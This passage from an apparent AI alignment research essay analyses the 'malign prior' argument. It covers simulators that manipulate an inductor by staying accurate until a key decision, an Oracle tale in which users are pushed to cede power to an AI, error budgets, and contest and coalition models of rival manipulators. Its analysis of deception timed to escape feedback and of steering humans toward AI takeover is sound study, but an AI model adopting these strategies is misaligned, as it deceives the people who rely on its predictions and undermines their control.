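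Wyeth similarly argues that coordination between separate universes may fail, but regularities in their values might still make them "push in a common direction." Wei Dai's suggestion that users should study the distribution of pushes, instead of assuming that they cancel, also presupposes some pattern. Selection is one source of regularity. Civilizations with no interest in other universes never broadcast, so every manipulator must care about what happens elsewhere, and most of them probably want other universes to have resources that can serve their goals.

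Matolcsi's story of the oracle that advises humanity to concede to its alien neighbors shows how a lopsided distribution of goals could settle a decision. The humans ask how likely it is that in ten years their President will approve of how they handled the alien crisis, first if they go to war and then if they give in. By ordinary reasoning, war is the better choice, because the humans would almost certainly win and the aliens' demands are burdensome and unjust.

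The Oracle thinks it is probably in a simulation, because simulating only the Oracle and its observations would take little computation, so there could be millions of simulated decisions for every real one. If the simulators favor the aliens, they will show a disapproving President to any simulated oracle that recommends war, and an approving one to any that recommends concession. An honest Oracle therefore has to report that concession is more likely to win approval.

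Matolcsi doesn't assume that the simulators agree with one another. The Oracle needs only a majority of them to favor the aliens, and it remarks that the majority could have favored the humans instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Oracle is 99.9 percent sure it is in a simulation, and that 60 percent of the simulators favor the aliens and 40 percent the humans. Ordinary reasoning gives a 90 percent chance of approval after a war and 10 percent after a concession. The Oracle then predicts a 40 percent chance of approval after a war and 60 percent after a concession. The simulators who favor the humans offset two thirds of the push from the others, but the remaining imbalance is 250 times what it takes to reverse the choice.

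According to Matolcsi, all of the simulators would want the users to cede power to an AI that serves the whole range of simulators' values, so on this question their manipulations would add up instead of canceling out. If the users keep control of their universe, a typical simulator gets nothing. If the AI takes over, each of a hundred equally weighted simulators might get a hundredth of what the universe can provide. If the simulators held 99.9 percent of the weight and the users asked whether they would be glad to have ceded power, the answer would be yes with a probability of about 99.9 percent, whatever the intended model predicted.

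The claim is too strong. Simulators whose values resemble the users' would do better if the users kept control. So might a simulator that mainly wants to prevent something many of the others want, since the AI would give those others a share too. But the simulators don't have to be unanimous. If a tenth of their weight opposed the transfer and the rest favored it, the net weight in favor would still be 80 percent of the total.

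The claim also depends on how the users phrase the question. Each simulator would most like an AI that serves it alone, so they would disagree again if asked an open question about which program to run next, like the one Xu imagines. They agree only when the alternative is that none of them gets anything.

### Whether anyone could know what the simulators want

Several commenters doubt that the Oracle could learn anything about its simulators' goals. One of them, replying to Matolcsi, accepts the simulation hypothesis but argues that it predicts everything and so supports no particular conclusion. A commenter on Wyeth's post makes the same argument and calls it an "invalid step" to infer other civilizations' values from being in a simulation. Another of Matolcsi's critics points out that the simulators might just as well be humans who had already won the war and wanted to counteract the aliens'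 influence on the Oracle.

Matolcsi concedes that the Oracle's inference about which values are common is speculative, but thinks that "non-zero information" about their distribution is enough for the argument to work. A superintelligent AI with a great deal of computing power, perhaps running simulations of its own, should be able to learn that much. Matolcsi also rejects the claim of total ignorance, arguing that the simulators clearly want power ceded to an AI that serves them all.

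The critic replied that this was the crux of their disagreement. Almost any set of values gives a civilization a reason to run simulations, just as almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire computing power. Being in a simulation is therefore about equally strong evidence for every set of values, and no amount of computation changes that. The critic also doubted that the distribution is well defined in general.

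The critic's point about evidence is sound, but it does not imply that the manipulations cancel out. If every kind of civilization is equally likely to run simulations, discovering that one is in a simulation does not change the odds between the kinds. If 60 percent of the civilizations that could run simulations have values like the aliens', the odds stay at 60 to 40. The manipulations would cancel out only if the odds were even to begin with, and the critic's argument gives no reason to expect that.

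The worry that the distribution is undefined applies more to simulation arguments in general than to the universal prior, which gives every program a definite weight once the users choose a universal machine. But those weights change with the machine. In the earlier example of machines U and V, suppose manipulator A favors one action while B and C favor the other. A then has 97 percent of the manipulators' weight on U and 0.04 percent on V. Even if the goals balanced to within one part in 1,250 on one machine, there would be no reason for them to balance on another.

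An inductor that could compute the universal prior would add up the programs' predictions, so any imbalance among the manipulators would affect the total without the inductor having to infer anyone's goals. The dispute matters for predictors that reason about the prior without running all its programs, as Matolcsi's Oracle does. How much such a predictor must know depends on how sure it is that simulators control what it will observe. If it is 99.9 percent sure, then in the two-action example it only has to be 50.04 percent confident about which side most simulators take. If it is 50 percent sure, it has to be 90 percent confident. "Non-zero information" is therefore enough only for a predictor that is already almost certain it is in a simulation.

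Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, argues in a review of Xu's post that a sufficiently capable mind could learn a good deal about its simulators. In Kosoy's allegory, seven wizards summon an enormously intelligent being to save their world from monsters. The being has no memories and wonders why it is itself rather than something else. It develops a theory, "metacosmology," of which universes with simple laws produce intelligent life and what kinds of civilization arise in them. It can estimate some statistics across these universes, though it cannot predict any one of them in detail. It concludes that it is in a simulation, estimates what the simulators want, and decides to serve them instead of the wizards.

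A commenter found it hard to imagine believing any argument of this kind with more than 95 percent confidence. By the arithmetic above, 95 percent would be enough, since an imbalance of about 4 percent among the simulators would then reverse the choice between the two actions. Kosoy replied that the doubt came from not knowing metacosmology, and asked the commenter to imagine that the theory explained the precise values of certain physical constants when nothing else could. In another exchange, Kosoy suggested that a constant might have its value because simulators like to simulate worlds with that value.

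Such evidence would come from the details of the world, not from the bare fact of being in a simulation, so it would avoid the objection that all values predict simulation equally well. Nobody has found any, and Kosoy presented the review as an informal picture, leaving the formal analysis for later.

### The comparison with Pascal's wager

Wyeth compares the malign prior argument to an argument for God's existence. It seems unlikely that one would happen to be conscious and not a rock, so perhaps a conscious creator made the universe and takes a personal interest in beings like itself. If so, one should work out what the creator wants. A critic of Matolcsi likewise called the Oracle's reasoning a Pascal's wager attack, and objected that without evidence, obeying the simulators might bring as much punishment as reward.

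The cancellation objection has the same form as the many gods objection to Pascal's wager, with manipulators in place of gods. Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is worth trying to believe in God even if his existence is uncertain, because belief might earn an infinite reward. The many gods objection is that other gods are possible too, and may want something else. Pasternack, in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager*, traces it to Diderot and Voltaire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* mention an extreme case from the philosopher Michael Martin, in which a "perverse master" punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't. If such a god is as likely as Pascal's, the argument gives no reason to wager either way.

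In both debates, the defense is that the rivals are not equally likely. Pasternack considers the reply that gods invented for the sake of the objection violate simplicity, while Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejects George Schlesinger's appeal to the simplest religious hypothesis. Theologians can dispute whether simplicity should count, but the universal prior favors simpler hypotheses by definition. The counterpart of the perverse master would be a civilization that rewards users for resisting manipulation. Such a goal takes no extra code, and neither does a plan to deviate. If the goal arose in one civilization in a thousand, those civilizations would have about a thousandth of the manipulators' weight, far too little to offset them.

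The analogy fails because Pascal's Wager involves infinite rewards and predictions do not. Duncan (2018), in *The Many-Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, criticizes an "ambitious" version of the objection, in which many gods each offer a chance of infinite reward, so no single choice is the only one with infinite expected value. Any positive probability of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, so two gods tie even if one is a million times more likely. In prediction, a manipulator with a million times the weight of its rival has a million times the influence, and the rival cancels only a millionth of it. The mere possibility of a rival with the opposite goal is therefore far from enough for cancellation.

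The wager's defenders have an answer that resembles Matolcsi's point about ceding power. Even if the gods disagree about which religion is right, it may still be rational to pick one and hope, provided they all prefer some religion to none. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the "ecumenical" response and attributes a version of it to Jeff Jordan. It also gives the counterargument that infinite rewards could come from machines instead of gods. If those machines delivered supreme pleasure to everyone, whatever they believed, belief would have no advantage.

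The counterpart of those machines is a foreign civilization that doesn't care what the users decide. In Pascal's wager, a source of infinite reward that is indifferent to belief makes every choice equally good. In an inductor, an indifferent civilization has no reason to distort its prediction, so it can keep predicting accurately, and its weight then supports the same prediction as the intended model. Suppose that a tenth of the foreign weight in the two-action example belonged to such civilizations. The better action would lead by 8 percentage points instead of 0.08, and the imbalance needed to reverse the choice would rise from 0.08 percent of the remaining manipulators' weight to about 9 percent. A modest amount of honest foreign weight would protect the users far better than a precise balance between opposing manipulators.

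## Staying accurate until the decision, and the limit on shared errors

A manipulator that predicts wrongly loses weight once the users see what happened. It therefore has to stay accurate until its deciding moment, when it distorts a prediction to influence a decision. Over a long series of decisions, each distortion that later observations expose moves weight from the manipulators to the intended model, and the manipulators' total weight is limited.

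### The error budget

Suppose the intended model currently has a posterior share of s. It gives the next outcome a probability of q, and the inductor, which combines all the programs, gives it a probability of P. Once the users have observed that outcome, the intended model's share becomes

s × q / P.

The inductor's extra loss on this prediction is log2(q/P), the number of bits by which its log loss exceeds the intended model's. The base-2 logarithm of s rises by exactly the same amount. Since a share can't exceed 1, its logarithm can't rise by more than log2(1/s) in total, so

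total extra loss from now on ≤ log2(1/s).

The limit works like a budget, and it holds whatever the manipulators want and however well they plan.

Rathmanner and Hutter give a bound on the errors still to come after n observations. It depends mainly on the length of the shortest program that can work out the true environment from the data so far. Before any data arrive, it is essentially the familiar bound set by the length of a program that produces the data. In their example, the data are one complicated image repeated forever, which takes about a million bits to describe. The bound on total errors allows for roughly a million, but after the image has appeared once, the bound on future errors allows for hardly any.

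The bound on future errors could also limit the manipulators' lead. If a short program could work out the users' world from the users' records, the bound would be small even if describing that world from scratch took a long program. Nobody knows how short a program that works from the records could be, since it would have to tell the users' world apart from a manipulator's imitation of it.

The budget can grow only by luck, when an outcome occurs that the intended model gave a lower probability than the manipulators did. If the intended model's probabilities are right, the chance that 1/s ever grows a hundredfold, which would add 6.6 bits to the budget, is at most 1 percent.

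### Sharing the budget among rivals

If a single manipulator has 1,000 times the weight of the intended model, s is 1/1,001 and the budget is 10 bits. With ten such manipulators, s is 1/10,001 and they share a budget of 13.3 bits rather than having 10 bits each. The table extends this invented case to more manipulators. Its last column shows how many times they could lower the probability of an outcome to 1 percent when the intended model assigns it probability 1, which uses 6.6 bits each time.

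| Rivals, each with 1,000 times the intended model's weight | Error budget | Distortions to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 bits | 1.5 |
| 10 | 13.3 bits | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 19.9 bits | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 29.9 bits | 4.5 |

A million civilizations therefore have only three times the budget of one, because every tenfold increase in their number adds the same 3.3 bits.

To get two such distortions, the ten rivals have to keep some weight on the true outcome the first time. They put 99 percent of the total weight on the false outcome and nearly 1 percent on the true one, perhaps by broadcasting accurate data through a few of their output channels. After the users see the truth, only the accurate 1 percent is left, and the intended model's share of what remains has risen from 0.01 percent to 1 percent. The second time, the rivals put all their weight on the false outcome and lose it. If they had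 done this the first time, they would have lowered the probability of the truth to 0.01 percent, but they would have lost all their weight on one decision.

Even two distortions in the inductor's whole future can be significant, because a manipulator that can choose which two decisions to distort will choose the ones that matter most to it.

Close decisions can also be changed with much smaller errors. Suppose a plan has a 49 percent chance of success, and the users adopt any plan that is more likely than not to succeed. Raising the forecast to 51 percent changes their decision and loses only about 0.0012 bits of accuracy on average, so ten rivals could make more than 11,000 such changes within the limit on shared errors. The users lose little each time because the plan was nearly good enough, but a manipulator might care a great deal about whether they adopt it.

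### When rivals deviate at different times

The ten rivals have different goals, so they will probably deviate at different moments. A rival that deviates alone can shift the prediction by at most its own share. It then drops out, and its share is split among the programs that predicted correctly, in proportion to their existing shares. Most of it goes to the other rivals, and a little goes to the intended model.

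Suppose that all ten deviate one at a time, each giving the true outcome no chance while the others stay accurate.

| Rival | Probability left for the true outcome | Extra loss | Intended model's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 0.15 bits | 0.011% |
| Fifth | 83% | 0.26 bits | 0.02% |
| Eighth | 67% | 0.58 bits | 0.05% |
| Ninth | 50% | 1 bit | 0.1% |
| Tenth | 0.1% | 10 bits | practically 100% |

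The total is still 13.3 bits, but the last rival uses three quarters of it. In the earlier choice between an action with a 90 percent chance of going well and one with a 10 percent chance, a lone deviator needs about 44 percent of the weight to reverse the users' decision, and only the last two rivals would have that much.

Each rival would therefore prefer the others to go first. This should delay manipulation, at least among rivals that can wait, which excludes any rival that cares about only one decision.

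If rivals deviate at the same moment in opposite directions on a yes-or-no question, one camp happens to predict the truth and keeps its weight. If the two camps have equal weight, the inductor loses only one bit, and the surviving camp faces no opponent at the next decision.

These results depend on the inductor adding up the predictions of all its programs. A predictor that followed only the program with the greatest weight would do much worse. The leading rival would deceive it completely and drop out, then the next would take its place, so ten rivals would cause ten full distortions instead of two. The total distortion would grow in proportion to the number of rivals rather than its logarithm, and the rivals would do best by deviating at different times.

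Cohen and Christiano discussed a related case, a predictor that queries a person for the answer when its leading programs give different predictions. Cohen expected manipulators to crowd into the same few important moments. Spreading out would help them all by using up the person's time, but no single manipulator would gain by doing it. Christiano replied that a competent manipulator would avoid a moment so crowded that the predictor was sure to query the person, and would find a less crowded one. His point seems right where many moments are similarly important, but weaker if one decision matters more than all the others combined.

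### Decisions without feedback

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, used guarantees of this kind to argue against Christiano in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Given enough data, the inductor predicts as well as the best program in any world a program could generate. Manipulators can keep their weight only by predicting equally well, which leaves them, in Wentworth's words, "zero degrees of freedom to use for influence." This holds even if they target only users whose universal machine suits them. Wentworth concluded that the problem must go away if users give the inductor enough data before asking it for anything, although nobody can compute how much is enough.

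Wentworth also pointed out that the guarantee covers only worlds that a program can generate. No program can compute the inductor's predictions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a world in which events depend on them. In an extreme case, someone could run a second copy of the inductor to find out what the first will predict, then make the opposite happen. The error budget still holds there, but it limits the inductor's errors only relative to an intended model that may itself predict badly. Users who act on the predictions live in such a world. Wentworth therefore thought that the danger came more from particular environments than from the inductor, and expected a good theory of predictors that are part of the world they predict to remove it.

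Christiano's reply concerned decisions on which the users get no feedback. If there are important decisions of this kind, and the manipulators can recognize them, they can distort their predictions for those decisions and stay accurate everywhere else. A distortion that no observation ever exposes doesn't reduce a manipulator's posterior weight, so ten rivals that together start with 99.99 percent of the posterior will still have it after a thousand such decisions. They would also have no reason to wait for one another, so the contest between opposing camps would repeat at each decision with the same weights.

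Even with feedback, collecting more data beforehand doesn't remove a manipulator that has been accurate all along. A 10-bit lead over the intended model is still 10 bits after a billion easy predictions. Two commenters under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* disagreed about this. One relied on the error bound, which also holds for a computable version of the inductor that limits the length and running time of programs. The other answered that a program with its own goals can predict very well on average, stay far below the bound and choose when to be wrong. The arithmetic supports the second commenter, since a manipulator with a 10-bit lead can push the probability of the truth down to 0.1 percent once.

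The second commenter added that such a program could lie about options the users are unlikely to choose. This gives an advantage to rivals who want to stop the users from doing something. A manipulator that gets the users to drop a good plan by predicting failure is not refuted, because they never see how the plan would have turned out, whereas one that gets them to adopt a bad plan by predicting success loses its weight when the plan fails. If both kinds start with equal weight, the discouraging kind should gain relative weight whenever the users adopt a plan that fails, and lose it only when they ignore its advice and the plan succeeds. Over many decisions, the inductor could become too pessimistic about anything the users haven't tried.

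Wentworth accepted the emphasis on feedback but understood it more broadly. He thought the key question was whether anyone could tell which decision was right in every class of cases that a manipulator could recognize, because users could then train the inductor on such cases in advance. Christiano replied that users would also have to find those cases. If they can't, they will first encounter them in practice, where even the first mistake could be catastrophic.

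Christiano agreed that manipulators don't matter much if the users get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a catastrophe. *Low stakes alignment* considers the easier setting in which no single decision matters much. A system may do badly for a while when its circumstances change, but retraining on new data corrects it, and it does little harm in total while adapting. Christiano compares this to a regret bound, which limits how much worse a learner does over a whole sequence than the best fixed choice would have done. In his exchange with Cohen, he applied the same idea to manipulators. They lose some probability each time they do harm, so the total harm they can do is limited.

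Suppose the users make a thousand decisions, each putting a thousandth of their resources at risk, and observe every outcome. If the intended model is nearly certain of an outcome, pushing that outcome's probability below 50 percent uses up about 1 bit of the rivals' budget. The ten rivals could do that at most 13 times, so the users would lose at most 1.3 percent of their resources. A million rivals could do it at most 29 times. If the users instead risked everything on one decision, even a single rival would have several times the budget it needed.

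### Simulators that start again

In the comment that Wyeth quotes, Wei Dai extends the argument about physical copies of the users' world. Once the manipulators interfere in a copy, it no longer matches the users' observations. Dai suggests that they could stop it soon afterwards and use its computing power for a new copy, starting from the state of the users' world without interference. The number of undisturbed copies would stay the same, so Dai concludes that the copies' combined weight would not fall relative to the original, however long the users went without seeing any interference.

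The error budget implies that this can't go on forever. Suppose that the copies together have 10,000 times the weight of the original, an advantage of 13.3 bits, and that at each important moment, 1 percent of their remaining weight belongs to copies in which the manipulators interfere. Each time the users see nothing unusual, the inductor loses about 0.015 bits compared with the intended model, so the advantage would run out after about 900 such moments. Copies that the manipulators haven't started yet don't replenish the weight, because the universal prior ignores running time and has included them from the beginning.

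Wyeth reaches a similar conclusion by counting. A complete description of a simulated world also has to specify the moment of interference. The moments worth interfering with could be defined as those with short descriptions. Fewer than 2^20 moments, or about a million, can have a description shorter than 20 bits. If the users made one prediction per second, such moments would make up at most one in 3,000 over a century and one in 300,000 over ten thousand years. As these moments become rarer, users who keep passing them without incident should eventually learn that they aren't in a simulation where anyone interferes.

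Rathmanner and Hutter describe a simpler case of the same pattern. After n ones, the inductor gives a zero a probability of about 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n. It therefore gives a zero a higher probability after exactly 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, though both probabilities are tiny. Rivals with no way to agree on a time might all choose easily described moments for a similar reason, which would make their deviations coincide more often than chance would.

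Wyeth doesn't think the simulators' falling weight settles the question. Description lengths grow very slowly over time, so the fear of interference might affect users for many years, particularly around important moments. The decline also protects users least at those moments, because the simulators' remaining weight is concentrated there.

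## What rivals spend to outweigh one another

Manipulators use resources from their own universe to gain weight in the prior. They have to simulate the users' world, work out what the inductor will observe and build something that broadcasts it. They could spend the same energy and computing power on other things they value, so whether the attempt is worthwhile depends on what they gain from it.

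In the exchange with Cohen, Christiano suggested that a civilization could reduce the resources it expects to spend by making the attempt with a probability of only 1 percent. The inductor adds up all the ways the civilization's history could go, so the civilization would lose about 7 bits of weight. Cohen objected that the expected benefit would fall in the same proportion. Someone who won't pay $100 for a pair of shoes could buy them with a probability of 1 percent, at an expected cost of $1, but would get the shoes only one time in a hundred.

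Christiano replied that trying less often reduces a manipulator's weight proportionally but its influence by less. In his example, a manipulator has 1,000 times the weight of the intended model. Trying half as often would barely reduce its share of the posterior, and trying 1 percent of the time would still leave it with 91 percent while using a hundredth of the resources. Christiano concluded that anyone who grants the manipulators a lead of X bits but expects the intended model to win must believe that the manipulators would try in fewer than one case in 2^X. For a lead of 10 bits, that is about one case in a thousand.

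This discount disappears when there are rivals, as Christiano acknowledged. If there are ten equal manipulators, one that tries half as often uses half the resources but loses nearly half its share, so Cohen's comparison to shoes is a good one after all.

### Posterior shares as a contest

Economists have a standard model for this kind of rivalry, named after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study how firms and lobbyists spend money to win favors from governments. In a Tullock contest, several parties compete for a prize, and none of them gets its effort back. If party i makes effort x_i and the prize is worth V, its payoff is

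V × x_i / (x_1 + … + x_n) − x_i.

Corchón points out in *The theory of contests* that the fraction is often a probability of winning but can also be the share of the prize that a party receives. The second reading fits an inductor, because a manipulator's posterior share is its weight divided by the total weight.

Most economic applications only assume the ratio. It requires, for example, that the odds between two contestants stay the same when a third drops out, which Corchón considers debatable. In a league of three teams, the weakest team's results against the other two can decide which of them finishes first. Posterior shares meet the requirement exactly, because removing a program from the total raises every other share by the same factor.

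Suppose that controlling a prediction is worth 1 to each manipulator, that a manipulator's weight is proportional to what it spends, and that it must spend 0.001 to match the intended model's weight. The intended model always has a share of the total weight, though nothing is spent on it.

A lone manipulator that spends x gets a share x / (x + 0.001) of the weight, for a net gain of x / (x + 0.001) − x. Its share grows at the rate 0.001 / (x + 0.001)² as it spends more, and it should stop when that rate falls to 1, because beyond that point it would spend more than it gained. This happens when x + 0.001 equals the square root of 0.001, or about 0.0316. The manipulator then spends about 3 percent of the prize and takes about 97 percent of the weight.

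With rivals, the rate becomes the effort of everyone else divided by the square of the total. If n equal rivals each spend x, and the intended model's tiny weight is left out, the condition is

(n − 1)x / (nx)² = 1, so x = (n − 1) / n².

Together, n rivals spend (n − 1) / n of the prize. The table also includes the intended model, which this formula omits, but including it barely changes the result when there are two or more rivals.

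| Manipulators | Total spending | Each one's share | Each one's gain after costs | Intended model's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% | 94% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 50% | 49.9% | 25% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.11% |
| 100 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

Ten rivals together spend 90 percent of the prize and end up with equal shares, so each nets 1 percent. If they acted as one, they could spend 3 percent in total and each keep more than 9 percent. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that they would bargain early for this reason. The wasted spending doesn't help the users. The intended model's share is about thirty times smaller against ten rivals than against one manipulator, which raises the error budget from 5 bits to nearly 10.

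### Rivals with longer programs

The ten rivals in the table are equally efficient, but a civilization whose programs are one bit longer gets half as much weight for the same spending. *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies* (Cornes and Hartley, 2001) analyzes contests in which each party has its own efficiency factor. Cornes and Hartley prove that m active parties waste at most (m − 1) / m of the prize, and waste this much only if they are identical. The results below apply their method to two manipulators and the same intended model.

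| How much longer the weaker rival's programs are | Leader's share | Weaker rival's share | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 49.9% | 49.9% | 50% |
| 1 bit | 67% | 33% | 44% |
| 3 bits | 89% | 10% | 19% |
| 5 bits or more | 97% | 0 | 3% |

A rival five bits behind does best by spending nothing, so the leader behaves as if it were alone. A leader may also prefer the contest to a settlement. By Corchón's formulas, a party about 2.4 times as efficient as its only opponent (a lead of only 1.3 bits) gains more from the contest than from splitting the prize evenly without one.

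Several equally efficient leaders drive out weaker rivals even faster. Cornes and Hartley show that if the leaders have efficiency a and the next best group has efficiency b, only the leaders spend anything once there are more than a / (a − b) of them. This threshold is 2 for rivals one bit behind and about 15 for rivals a tenth of a bit behind.

This could leave far fewer manipulators with small shares of the weight. In the earlier model with a growth rate of 0.9, half of the manipulators' weight was spread over about 590 civilizations, but that model assumed that all of them could take part without spending anything. If civilizations have to spend resources to gain weight, the leader and the two civilizations one bit behind it push everyone else out. The leader then gets about 60% of the manipulators' weight, and the other two get about 20% each.

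### Whether futility deters everyone

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* discusses the objection that civilizations wouldn't try to manipulate the prior because they would expect to fail. The contest partly supports this objection, since rivals deter one another and those with longer programs may stay out altogether. But they can't all stay out, because a civilization competing alone would win the whole prize with even the smallest effort, as Corchón proves for contests in general.

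The intended model complicates the proof slightly, because a manipulator always has at least that model to outweigh. With the numbers above, the first small amount of resources a manipulator uses still returns a thousand times as much. For nobody to try, matching the intended model's weight would have to take at least as many resources as the whole prize is worth, whether there is one potential manipulator or a million.

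Another critic told Christiano that manipulators would get only a "pretty measly influence" because so many others with opposing values would be competing with them. The critic suggested they might prefer to use their computing power for something else, such as simulating happy copies of themselves. Christiano replied that if most of them gave up for this reason, the remaining few would have a great deal of influence, which would attract more. He expected the process to settle at a point where manipulators hold a large majority of the weight.

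In the contest model, that conclusion depends on how many resources it takes to match the intended model. The table shows the share the intended model keeps.

| Cost of matching the intended model | Against 1 manipulator | Against 10 | Against a very large number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the prize | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% of the prize | 32% | 11% | 10% |
| 50% of the prize | 71% | 52% | 50% |
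| The whole prize or more | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Christiano is right if matching the intended model takes few resources, as he believes. If it takes resources worth half the prize, the users keep at least half of the weight no matter how many manipulators there are.

These figures leave out the cost of getting started. A manipulator has to learn how users in other universes employ the prior before it can broadcast anything, and Xu describes this as a relatively fixed cost. Each of n equal rivals nets about 1/n² of the prize from the contest, so if the fixed cost is 1 percent of the prize, about ten will take part. Together they then spend as much as the prize is worth, 90 percent of it on the contest and 10 percent on fixed costs. If the fixed cost were a millionth of the prize, about a thousand could take part. The fixed cost per decision could well be that small, because a civilization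 that targets many universes can reuse much of its research.

Competing would require far more computation upfront if the users' data depended on precise details of their history. Suppose the data contain 20 details that an exact simulation would get right and a rough one could only guess at even odds. The rough simulation would lose a factor of about a million in weight, so only civilizations able to run exact simulations could compete. Christiano thought the need for exact simulation might make the universal prior harmless when updated on real data. But he added that this probably doesn't matter, because interest from civilizations in a few very large universes would be enough.

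### What effort can buy

In a Tullock contest, doubling a contestant's spending doubles its weight without limit, but a civilization's weight in the universal prior has a ceiling. A civilization can raise its weight by trying more often, until it always tries, and by controlling more output channels, but it cannot simplify its physics or shorten the description of a channel. Xu's point that a few small regions may account for most of the available influence implies that some civilizations would reach their ceiling using few resources.

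A low ceiling on useful spending reduces the waste. If none of the ten equal rivals can usefully spend more than 1 percent of the prize, each spends that much, and the total is 10 percent of the prize instead of 90.

The ceiling also brings back the long tail of participants. In the model with a growth rate of 0.9, suppose that a civilization reaches its ceiling after spending a thousandth of the prize. The leaders can no longer push the total weight high enough to drive the others out, so about 170 civilizations take part instead of three. Together they spend about 17 percent of the prize. Because nearly all of them have reached the ceiling, program length again determines their shares.

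Returns to spending might also diminish gradually. Corchón shows that if a party's impact is its effort raised to a power e of at most 1, n rivals together spend e × (n − 1) / n of the prize. If e is one half, so that a manipulator has to spend four times as much to double its weight, ten rivals spend 45 percent of the prize. If e is one tenth, they spend 9 percent. The 90 percent they spend when e is 1 is closer to a worst case than to an estimate, at least where influence is proportional to posterior share.

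A manipulator's influence is not always proportional to its share of the weight. When users choose between two actions and two opposed manipulators hold nearly all the weight, the one with slightly more gets its way completely, so the other could win the whole prize by spending slightly more. They would keep outspending each other until spending approached the value of the prize and one did better to quit. The winner could then cut back, which would tempt the loser to return, so no level of spending is stable. The proportional model suits manipulators that influence many decisions, some close and some lopsided, because extra weight then wins a few more of them.

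The equilibrium also requires each rival to respond optimally to the others' spending, which none of them can observe. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* suggests that coordination may also be difficult because no computable universe contains a device that calculates the universal prior, so the inhabitants of such universes may find it hard to reason about one another. Mistakes would not necessarily hurt the manipulators. If each of ten rivals wrongly believed it was alone, it would spend 3 percent of the prize, take 10 percent of the weight and gain 7 percent of the prize, seven times what it would gain if all ten knew about one another.

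### Whether the inhabitants can control an output channel

Cohen had a more basic objection, which would make all this spending pointless. He modeled the universe as a Turing machine that computes on work tapes and writes its predictions on a separate output tape. The inhabitants exist on the work tapes, where nothing depends on what the output tape contains, so they can never find out how the machine turns their world into output.

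In Cohen's example, a machine with ten internal states has 80 output instructions, one for each combination of state and symbols it can read. Each instruction is equally likely to write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. That leaves 3^80 possible sets of instructions, or about 127 bits of uncertainty, even if the inhabitants know everything else about their physics. For every machine that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally likely one writes a 0. Inhabitants who want the next bit to be a 1 therefore seem to have no reason to prefer any action, and intelligence and effort don't help because there is nothing to learn.

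Cohen also concluded that if the inhabitants thought they existed only because their output had matched someone's data so far, the safest policy would be to carry on as usual. Simple parts of their world would be unlikely to produce such complicated data, so the inhabitants should expect the output to reflect their society's most complex features. They could not easily change these features by taking over some unimportant corner of their universe.

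Christiano answered that the inhabitants don't need to know which way their output is read, because they broadcast the users' whole data stream, not just the next bit. Suppose the users have observed 0110 and the inhabitants want them to predict a 1 next. The inhabitants encode 01101, perhaps as a series of extremely energetic photons, with one frequency for 0 and another for 1. A program that reads the frequencies the right way around outputs 01101 and pushes the prediction toward 1. A program that reads them the wrong way around outputs 10010. The first bit contradicts the data, so the program loses all its weight and can't push the prediction toward 0. The observed data therefore break the symmetry Cohen described.

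This seems to me decisive against the argument from symmetry, but it doesn't settle how much weight the readable channels have. Cohen accepted that the inhabitants could have some effect. They can expect their output to be simple given their world, so writing a particular 1,000-bit string somewhere makes the output more likely to contain it. He still thought such control would be extremely limited and imprecise.

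Christiano replied that the inhabitants only have to do better than the camera, which also takes a long description to pick out. In an example with made-up numbers, he supposed that a fraction 2^(−1000) of all rules would read a given camera, while 2^(−600) would read the highest-energy events in the universe, which an advanced civilization could control. The civilization would then lead by 400 bits, even though it was almost certainly wrong about any particular rule. They then disputed how many bits each step requires.

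The inhabitants also don't have to rely on a single rule. They could build an enormous number of cameras, arrange star-sized clumps of matter in a pattern and produce the most energetic events in their universe, all carrying the same data. Christiano claimed that for any plausible rule that reads a camera, he could describe a simpler one that reads something such a civilization controls. He admitted that the camera has some advantages, since it exists earlier in history and in a world with less going on.

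How well the contest model describes the rivals depends on how the likelihood is spread over these channels. If a civilization can control thousands of them and all are about equally likely, each one adds about the same weight, so its weight grows in proportion to the resources it uses and rivals have reason to keep adding more. But if one channel is much likelier than the rest, controlling it gives a civilization most of the weight it can get, and using more resources would gain it very little.

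## How rivals could coordinate, and what stands in the way

Ten equally matched manipulators that compete freely for one decision each keep about 1 percent of its value after subtracting the resources they use. If they acted together, each could keep more than 9 percent. They therefore have good reason to form a coalition, a group of manipulators in different universes that acts on one agreed set of goals. But they cannot send messages between universes, so each would have to work out by reasoning alone who the others are, what they want and whether they will cooperate.

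Besides saving resources, a coalition gains by putting its members' combined weight behind one answer. Suppose the users ask which program to run next and pick the answer to which the inductor assigns the highest probability. Ten manipulators each hold 10 percent of the weight, ignoring the intended model's tiny share, and back ten different programs, so chance decides a ten-way tie. If three of them agree on a single program, it gets 30 percent and the other seven programs get 10 percent each. The users then pick the coalition's program every time, although 70 percent of the weight backs other programs. If that program serves its three backers equally, each of them has exchanged a one-in-ten chance of the whole prize for a certain third of it.

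This gain would disappear if the users picked a program at random, in proportion to its probability. The coalition would then win 30 percent of the time, the same as its members' combined chance without the deal.

The loners can also respond in kind. Any six of the ten can secure the prize by agreeing with one another. However the ten divide the prize, the six with the smallest shares hold at most 60 percent of it between them, so they would gain by forming a new alliance and taking all of it. Rivals who could talk might therefore go on forming and breaking alliances indefinitely. Rivals who can't talk can only settle on an arrangement that each expects the others to think of too, and a coalition of everyone is an obvious candidate.

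### Taking turns by lottery

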